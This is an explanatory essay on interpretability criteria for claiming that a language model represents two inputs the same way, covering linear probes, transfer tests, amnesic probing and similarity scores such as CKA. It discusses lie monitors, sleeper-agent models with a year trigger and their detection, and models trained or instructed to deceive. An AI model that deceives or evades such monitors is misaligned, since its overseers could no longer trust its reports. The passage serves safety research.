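# When does an AI model represent two inputs the same way? Criteria for claims about consistent values and goals

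## What does it mean to represent two inputs the same way?

Interpretability research studies the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, in order to explain and predict what the network does. Researchers often conclude that a language model represents two situations "the same way". For example, they might find that a model represents lying to a customer the same way as lying to a colleague. Such findings matter for AI safety because they could support a general claim about a model's values or goals when the model has been tested in only a few situations.

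Researchers use two kinds of criteria to justify claims that a model represents two inputs the same way. The label-decoding criterion is met if a trained decoder outputs the same human label, such as "lie", from the network's internal state on each input. An equivalence criterion is met if some relation holds between the two internal states, regardless of how a human would label what they share. The two criteria can give different results, and each has several versions.

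### Activations, layers and directions

A language model turns text into numbers and uses them to predict the next piece of text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the steps with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" comes to include information from "New". A small network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

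An activation is the vector at a given layer and position. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding splits the network in two at that point. The upstream part maps an input $x$ to its activation $h(x)$, and the downstream part maps $h(x)$ to the output.

A direction is another vector in the same space. To read a property from an activation, a researcher measures how far the activation extends along the direction. To change the model's behaviour, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and lets the remaining layers run. Both practices lean on the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as a sum:

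$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

Here each $c_i$ is a fixed vector for one concept present in the input. If the formula held exactly, every lie would add the same vector to the activation, and "the same way" would be easy to define. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) points out that much work on steering and alignment assumes that concepts are stable directions. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and edit activations, includes among the field's common assumptions the idea that a concept's representation stays the same across contexts. It adds that critics have challenged these assumptions and that a concept may not have a single representation.

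### Why identical activations are the wrong test

The most literal criterion is that a model represents two inputs the same way when they produce the same activation. This is useless because different inputs almost never do.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, almost surely give different prompts different last-token activations. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a real-analytic function of the network's parameters. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial parameters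 therefore also do so with probability one. The proof then shows that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts pairwise, about five billion comparisons per model, and found no collisions, defined as distances below one millionth, at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten closest prompts and found no collisions among more than 343 billion further pairs per model. The proof does not cover the finite precision of real computers, but compressing the weights to four bits produced no collisions either.

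Comparing the model's outputs instead does not help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the same argument extends to the probabilities a model assigns to the next token, which almost surely differ between two different prompts, even if the only difference is a stray comma. So even someone who cares only about behaviour needs a rule for which differences to ignore.

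### A rule for what to ignore

Mathematicians call a relation an equivalence relation if everything stands in it to itself, if it runs both ways, and if it chains, so that $x \sim y$ and $y \sim z$ give $x \sim z$. Any map produces one. As *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) sets out, a map $f$ splits its inputs into classes, where the class of $x$ contains every $z$ with $f(z) = f(x)$. For activations, the recipe is to choose a map $g$ that throws away what should not count, and to compare what remains:

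$$x \sim x' \quad\text{when}\quad \text{distance}\big(g(h(x)),\, g(h(x'))\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad x, x' \in D$$

The claim that a model represents two inputs the same way has no definite meaning until we specify the map $g$ applied to the activations, the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the set of inputs $D$ over which the claim should hold. For example, all inputs count as the same if $g$ sends every activation to zero, but no two do if $g$ changes nothing and the tolerance is zero.

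With this tolerance, the relation is no longer transitive. Suppose $g$ gives one number for how dishonest a statement is, and inputs within 1 of each other count as the same. A white lie at 0 matches an exaggeration at 0.8, and the exaggeration matches a fraud at 1.6, but the white lie and the fraud do not match. Comparing neighbours pair by pair therefore cannot show that a whole context is uniform. To show that, a researcher has to bound the largest distance between any two readings, or sort the readings into bins and accept that some near neighbours will fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

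*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) studies models that reason in vectors instead of written steps. It requires two inputs to share a representation exactly when the model's outputs for them mean the same thing. "Is 13 prime, and why?" and "Determine whether 13 is a prime number and justify the answer" should therefore share a representation, provided the model gives both equivalent answers. "Is 14 prime, and why?" should have a different one, though it differs from the first question by only one token. In practice, nobody can compute sameness of meaning exactly, so the paper uses proxies such as the similarity between text embeddings of the outputs.

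### Where the rule comes from

A decoder maps activations to something simpler, so label decoding fits the general form as well as any equivalence criterion does. The criteria differ in where $g$ comes from.

The equivalence between inputs most often comes from human labels. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) defines a probe as a classifier $g$ that maps a layer's activation to a predicted property. A researcher trains the probe on examples that people have labelled, and those people decide which differences between inputs to ignore. Two inputs are then equivalent when the probe gives both the same label, such as "lie".

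Another criterion is geometric. For example, $g$ might keep an activation's direction and discard its length, so two inputs match when the angle between their activations is small. This comparison uses no labels, but the researcher still chooses direction over length and one layer over another.

A network can also learn the map from pairs of inputs. *Common Variable Learning and Invariant Representation Learning using Siamese Neural Networks* (2015) describes an early version, in which two sensors measure a common variable, each with its own disturbances. A function that gives two measurements the same value exactly when the common variable is equal in effect maps each measurement to its equivalence class. The people who collect the pairs don't need to name the common variable, but their choice of pairs determines which variable the function can recover.

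The last origin is the network's later computation. Two activations are equivalent if the remaining layers do the same thing with them, which researchers can test by swapping parts of one activation into another. Seddik and Fard's rule is of this kind because the model's outputs define the classes. Of the four origins, this is the only one in which the network's computation determines what counts as a difference, although the researcher must still decide which differences in output are too small to matter.

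The results can differ. A probe could classify both the customer and the colleague inputs as "lie" while the later layers respond to the two activations in unrelated ways. Or the later layers could respond in the same way to two inputs that every human labeller would label differently.

### One model or two

Much of the literature on "similar representations" compares how two models represent the same inputs, rather than whether one model represents two inputs the same way. For example, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses groups of one anchor sentence and 50 neighbours that share a property, such as the same meaning in different wording or the same grammar with different meanings. It has 150 groups for each of five properties, and it scores how similar the pattern of distances within the groups is across models. Although the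 groups are called "linguistic equivalence classes", a high score does not mean that either model represents the members of a group as equivalent. Two models could both place a set of paraphrases far apart and still get a perfect score if the pattern of distances is the same in both.

Other work defines sameness between whole functions or explanations. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) counts two neurons as encoding the same quantity when an invertible function converts one into the other, as with a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) covers when interpretations of two networks are equivalent. Neither definition directly addresses whether one network represents two inputs the same way.

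Mixing up the two questions leads to the mistake of ignoring rotation when comparing activations within one model. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that rotating all of a layer's activations leaves the network's function unchanged if the weights that read them are adjusted to match. Rotating the activations without adjusting those weights changes the function. Two separately trained models each have their own later layers, so there is good reason to ignore rotation when comparing them. Inside one model, the same later layers read the activations from both customer service and code review. If the code-review activations were a rotated copy of the customer-service ones, a similarity score that ignores rotation would be perfect, but the later layers would generally process the two differently. Since the claim at issue is about one model's values across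 contexts, its $g$ cannot ignore rotation.

### Present, used, and used the same way

A finding about an activation can support claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is presence, which means that the activation carries information about, for example, whether the input involves a lie. A stronger claim is use, which means that this information affects what the model does. The strongest is consistent use, which means that the information plays the same role in every context the claim covers, such as customer service and code review.

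The injectivity theorem shows why the mere presence of information in an activation is a nearly worthless criterion. If every prompt has its own activation, then any property determined by the prompt is present in the activation, even in an untrained network with random parameters. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still in the activation, but in a form the probe cannot read.

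*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science employ the concept of representation, distinguishes useful information from usable information. Information is useful if it is relevant to the system's goals, and usable if its format allows a later process to read it. The signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, which is useful, but the brain must process them much further before a simple decoder could extract it. A rat in a maze may have information about the texture of the walls in a readable format but no need for it. Usability depends on the process or person reading the information. An encrypted file, for example, is usable only by someone with the key. A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a format that later layers could plausibly read. Baker and colleagues class this as potential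 use, along with comparisons of distance patterns between systems.

Showing that a system actually uses a representation requires an intervention. In the review's neuroscience example, stimulating a brain region produces face-like percepts and damaging it impairs face recognition, which is evidence that the region represents faces. For a language model, changing the internal state has to change the output as we would expect from the state's supposed content. Philosophers who have written on language models set similar requirements. Harding requires that the system use the information to perform a task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires that the state play a causal role in behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings. Researchers do not always hold their own papers to this standard. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues ran at a 2024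 conference, some attendees thought of representation in terms of actual use but published based on potential use, and none did the reverse.

Even a successful intervention does not show whether a model uses a representation consistently. Harding defines use relative to a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are, so evidence from one task alone does not transfer to another. Uniformity, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief-like representation, comes closest to describing what is missing. It requires the same way of decoding to work across subject areas. If a model stores truth along one direction for geography and along the same direction with the sign reversed for arithmetic, they count that as two ways of decoding, so the representation fails the standard.

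Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in Google's Gemma 3 model, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a "factuality" direction using yes/no questions with no conversation before them, and it separated true from false answers cleanly on held-out questions. After a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day", false answers lay further towards the "factual" end than true ones. An "ethics" direction flipped too. The factuality direction might have tracked the expected answer all along, and matched the truth only by coincidence, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness. The readings for general questions held, but those for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" inverted. In both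 experiments the information was still present, since reversing the sign would have recovered it, but the same reading of the direction did not hold in every context.

Safety work needs consistent use because its tools are applied to cases unlike the examples they were built from. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how models will act in unseen situations. A developer can only build a lie detector from cases where the truth is known, but needs it for cases where the truth is unknown. Separate decoders that were each accurate in one context wouldn't help in a new one. A monitor whose direction had flipped in the new context would be worse than none, because it would label lies as honest. The paper describes the idea that generalization arises from shared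 computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. That gives some reason to expect consistent use, but whether a given model shares computation for honesty across two given contexts still has to be tested.

### Room for error

Any account of representation must also allow a model to misrepresent. If an activation represents whatever it correlates with, mistakes are impossible by definition. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone's, so an account based on information alone cannot identify the error. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the problem to neural networks. Suppose a "horse" vector also activates for a cow at night. On a purely correlational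 reading, the vector means "horse or cow at night", so activating for the cow is not a mistake.

Researchers can defend any claim of consistency in the same way. Suppose a "lie" direction activates for lies to colleagues and for most lies to customers, but not for false sales talk. One researcher might conclude that the model represents lying but sometimes fails to recognise it, and another that it represents "lying, except for sales talk" and always recognises it. The correlations fit both conclusions, but the two descriptions attribute different values to the model.

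Choosing between them requires a standard that does not depend on when the direction activates. Baker and colleagues suggest using the system's task. For Harding, an activation misrepresents when it leads later layers to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. The dialogue's speakers appeal to what training selected the vector for, and one commenter prefers to ask whether the model then makes bad predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate condition for misrepresentation redundant for beliefs, since anything that marks sentences as true can mark the wrong ones. Yetman also leaves it off the list and warns against tying representation to success, because a map read with its compass rose reversed will reliably lead a traveller astray but is still a map. Under any of these views, a claim of consistency still needs the standard to be set in advance, because a researcher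 who picks the concept after seeing where the direction activates can always find one that the model follows without exception.

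## What does decoding the same label show?

The decoder in the label-decoding criterion is usually a linear probe. What a successful probe shows depends on which examples the researcher trained it on and which it then labeled correctly.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to detect lies. The researcher collects a few thousand statements, asks people to label each one as honest or as a lie, and runs them all through the model. For each statement, the researcher saves the activation at one layer and position, often the last token. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then sets some examples aside and fits a probe to the rest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write a linear probe as

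$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For a yes/no label, $W$ is a single direction $w$. The probe computes the score $w \cdot h + b$, which $g$ converts into a probability that the statement is a lie. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the human labels.

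The researcher then measures accuracy on the examples set aside. Many studies report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking.

High held-out accuracy shows that this kind of probe can recover the label from activations at this layer, for inputs like the test inputs. Barez and colleagues explain several limits of this evidence. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe may also itself do much of the computation needed to identify the label.

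### Pooled training and transfer tests

Suppose the researcher pools examples from customer service and code review, fits one probe, and finds that it detects lies almost perfectly in both. This doesn't show that the model represents lying the same way in both contexts.

To see why, let $d_A$ be the direction from honest statements to lies in customer service, and $d_B$ the same direction in code review, both scaled to length one. Let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Ignore noise, and assume that the midpoint between lies and honest statements is zero in both contexts. A pooled probe can use the direction $w = d_A + d_B$, which gives

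$$w \cdot d_A = w \cdot d_B = 1 + \cos\theta$$

This is positive unless the two directions are exactly opposite, so the pooled probe can separate lies from honest statements in both contexts even if the directions are perpendicular. A transfer test fits the probe in customer service alone and applies it unchanged to code review. That probe points along $d_A$, so its score for code-review lies is $d_A \cdot d_B = \cos\theta$. At 90 degrees the score is zero and the probe performs at chance. At 120 degrees the pooled probe still classifies everything correctly, but the transferred probe scores code-review lies as more honest than honest statements.

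Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found nearly the largest possible AUROC gap between two probes for the same label. In his game, the system prompt states a secret bit, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial he evaluated. A probe fitted to read the true bit on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

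Despite the low score, the model may still have represented the truth when it lied. The probe was trained on ally trials, where the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so it could have learned to read either one. On rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the required answer. A failed transfer test can mean that the model stores a property differently in the new context, or that the probe was reading a different property from the start. To tell these apart, a researcher can train a probe on examples where the candidate properties disagree and then test it in a further context. Jayabahu's comparison is also limited because the probe fitted on both roles had about twice as many examples and may be reading a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit.

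A transfer test also requires the probe to stay frozen. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the system prompt and fitted a new probe for each. These probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Most of the variation therefore came from refitting the probe, though the low scores could look as if some prompts had reversed the representation.

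### Can the probe do the work itself?

Most of the classic objections to probing come from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe detects a property in the activations or just learns the task. They trained probes to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

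A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags but only 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. The hidden-layer probe's high accuracy was therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang proposed choosing probes that do well on real tags and badly on random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. A lie probe carries a similar risk if its training and test sets share scenarios, because it can memorise which scenarios contain lies.

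Others questioned the control task itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a learned prompt, which scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A word's random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations encode, so success on the control task is partly due to the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how compactly the activations and a probe together can encode the labels. This score counts the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, so a property scores well if a simple probe can extract it. It also avoids the tuning that Hewitt and Liang needed to find selective probes.

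Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more radical objection. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. Let $T$ be the label, $S$ the sentence and $f(S)$ its activations in BERT, a language model from 2018. Processing a signal can never add information about the label. If every sentence has its own activations, $f$ also has an inverse that recovers the sentence, so

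$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;f(S)) \ge I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) = I(T;S)$$

If different sentences always have different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that they do, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a version of this for decoder-only models. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language but nothing about the model. The result also implies that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, contrary to the usual preference for simple ones.

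Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations yielded more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. They yielded more information about grammatical relations between words in every language, but at most about 12% more.

The standard reply is that ease of extraction matters more than the amount of information, because later layers can use only what they can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. On this view, a probe's success is informative because the probe is restricted, and it supports a claim about the format of the information.

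### Does the model need the information?

A probe may easily decode information that is useless for the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. The probe scored 82.8% on one network, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%.

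Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for a network of the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Their method suggests a fix, which is to compare the model with one whose training task didn't require the property, and to attribute only the difference in accuracy to the task. That comparison is hard to make for a modern language model, because representing lies helps it predict novels, court transcripts and arguments on forums. A lie probe could therefore succeed whether or not the model's own behaviour depends on honesty.

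Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property and checking whether behaviour changed. For a probe with direction $w$, the removal step is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This deletes the part of the activation that lies along $w$. They then fitted a new probe to what was left, deleted its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% correctly.

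| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Number of directions | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
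| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's word prediction, although probes could read them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The random control matters most for grammatical relations, because removing them deletes 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting any 738 ruins word prediction. That result is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger.

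The result also depended on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. This fits Harding's view that whether a system uses information depends on the task.

Amnesic probing, which removes information from a model to see whether its behaviour changes, can mislead whatever the result. If behaviour does not change, Barez and colleagues note, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same output. If it does change, the removal may have damaged something else. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output step. Word prediction recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which means the removal had destroyed other information.

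### Readable but not used

Several studies from 2026 find the same gap between reading and use in larger language models, on tasks closer to safety.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked the gap through training in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four families of tasks included answering despite distracting cues and answering against a learned bias. At every model size, linear probes could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onward. The models' answers took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answers rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

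Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was indistinguishable from random. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. No reliable causal effect appeared, and chance alone would produce about two results outside the normal range. The data are therefore better evidence that a direction can be readable without being causal than that representations become readable before they become causal, as Xun describes them. Xun also tested only the direction each probe found, so the models may have used the same variable through other directions.

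In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, such as by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted probes on questions that agreed with common sense and applied them unchanged to 80 that did not. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes/no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did much worse than those trained on the true labels, so memorisation does not explain the gap.

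In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, removing the direction for the causal answer reduced the difference between the model's outputs on paired questions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Yet changing the activation's value along the causal-answer direction barely affected yes/no accuracy. Copying in the whole activation from a matching common-sense question corrected 57.1% of the wrong answers, but the copy was made at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so it carried over almost everything that determines the model's answer to the common-sense question.

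The model could use the information in one answer format but mostly failed to in another. When Ding and Zhang asked it to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A" as lettered options, it scored 98.8%, against 26.3% for the ordinary yes/no question. However, they acknowledge that their original labels were partly confounded with the format of the question. On a stricter set of questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's probe and its yes/no answers were both always right, so this test supports the probe but shows no gap between the probe and the answers. The probes were also sensitive to wording. Each was at least 95% accurate on questions in its own template, but average accuracy fell to 67.2% on other templates.

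A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

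Tiwari and colleagues flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers by removing features on both lists, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The flips did not make the model more honest, because they mostly changed answers from "true" to "false" regardless of whether the statements were true (86 answers in a sample of 800, against 4 that changed the other way). So even when a probe's direction as a whole affects behaviour, a change in the probe's reading may come from features that the model's answer hardly depends on.

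More accurate probes may be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing a direction found by a probe from each of three models. Removing the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the weaker probe's score was statistically significant. Removing the one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced the rate at which the model flipped its answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and Xun's probes show that even near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee an effect. The gap between decoding and causal influence also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between broader and narrower concepts. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both measures,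 while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding scores but little causal influence.

### The case for labels

Labels are still needed, because a safety claim is about a named property, such as honesty, and labels connect the activations to that property. They also suit some uses of interpretability well. For example, the readings of a monitor that flags lies for human review must correlate with lying in the situations where it operates, but the model need not act on the direction that the monitor reads. For such a monitor, a transfer test across realistic contexts matters more than an intervention.

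Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. The label may explain only part of this result. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that triggered and normal activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A detector can therefore work very well without showing that the model has a general representation of danger.

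Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and for generating hypotheses, but consider it a misuse to judge a model's safety or alignment from probe results alone. Equivalence criteria have the opposite weakness to that of probes. They can show that a model processes two inputs identically, but not whether the inputs share honesty, a polite tone or a mention of money. Finding out requires comparing the shared part of the activations with labelled examples of honest and dishonest behaviour.

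## What do similarity scores show?

A similarity score compares the geometry of two sets of activations and returns one number. Researchers mostly use these scores to judge whether two networks, or a network and a brain, represent the same inputs in similar ways. The scores use no labels, so they count as equivalence criteria. Each score ignores some geometric differences, and philosophers were arguing about which differences matter before most of the scores existed.

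### Can two different networks mean the same thing?

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of a network's activations lies in their positions in a "state space" with one axis for each neuron. Two inputs have similar meanings for the network when their activations are close together in this space. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that closeness makes sense only within one space. Two brains have different neurons and connections, so their spaces have different axes. To match the axes, we would already have to know which ones mean the same thing, but Churchland was trying to explain sameness of meaning.

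Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that we can compare the distances between points within each space without matching the axes. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours, giving different networks different encodings of the samples. For each network, they measured the distance between every pair of hidden activations, then correlated these distances across networks. Networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87, and those with three different encodings had correlations above 0.8.

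The second figure is less impressive because the distances between the raw inputs in those three encodings already had correlations of about 0.6 or higher. A fourth encoding, which numbered the samples, is a better test because its input distances had almost no correlation with the others. After training, its hidden distances correlated only somewhat less than the rest. The numbers still carried some information about colour, though, because the samples were in colour order. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes a larger version from 2000, which compared the rank order of the distances. Networks with three to ten hidden units all arranged the colours similarly.

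Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that this method compares brain states, and that similar brain states need not have similar contents. For example, suppose a pattern in a small group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep the connections among them, the pattern may no longer cause fleeing, or anything else. They also pointed out that two things are only ever similar in some respect, and that the respect can matter a great deal, since a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without.

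Shea considers a match on the distance test strong evidence that two networks' states have the same contents, if the networks learned the same task from the same samples. He does not think the same contents require a match, because two networks could group the samples identically but arrange the groups differently.

The objection about axes does not apply to a single model, because its neurons are the same in customer service and in code review. The other two objections still apply. The model's activations in the two contexts might be similar with respect to politeness but not honesty, and similar activations might have different effects when the rest of the network is in a different state.

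### RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance

Suppose we run $M$ inputs through two systems. Let $X$ be a table whose row $x_i$ is the first system's activation on input $i$, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the second system. We subtract each column's average, so both sets of activations are centred on zero.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a descendant of the distance test. It correlates the two lists of distances between inputs:

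$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \underset{i<j}{\text{corr}}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big)$$

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. The entry of $XX^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, which is large when both are long and point the same way. CKA treats $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ as two long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

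$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{Tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

Here $\text{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance rotates and reflects one set of activations until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures what is left over:

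$$P(X,Y) = \min_{R}\ \lVert X - YR\rVert_F \quad\text{where } R \text{ is a rotation or reflection}$$

| Score | What it compares | Changes to all activations that it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Distances between inputs | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling |
| Procrustes distance | Activations after the best rotation | Shifts, rotations and reflections, and rescaling only if both sets are first scaled to the same size |

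### Adapting the scores to two contexts

We have to adapt these scores to compare two contexts in one model. We could write each scenario twice, once for customer service and once for code review, and let row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ be the model's activations on the two versions of scenario $i$. For example, one pair might be a support agent who hides a billing error and a programmer who hides a bug. The formulas still apply because they require only matched rows.

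A high score now means that the model arranges the customer-service scenarios in the same pattern as their code-review counterparts. The score depends on how a person chooses to pair the scenarios. If the two versions of each scenario also share a length or a tone, the score could be high for that reason alone. Shuffling the pairs gives a baseline for the score, but it can't show whether a high score comes from honesty or from something else the two versions share.

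All three scores also ignore rotation, which is a mistake within one model. Suppose we drop the rotation and the centring and simply measure $\lVert X - Y\rVert_F$. For any direction $w$,

$$\lVert Xw - Yw\rVert \le \lVert X - Y\rVert_F\,\lVert w\rVert$$

If the raw distance is small, no direction can give very different readings in the two contexts. But it will rarely be small, because a model that can do both jobs has to represent which one it is doing. A test for sameness should therefore be less strict than requiring a small raw distance, but stricter than requiring a high score on the standard similarity measures.

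### What CKA averages over

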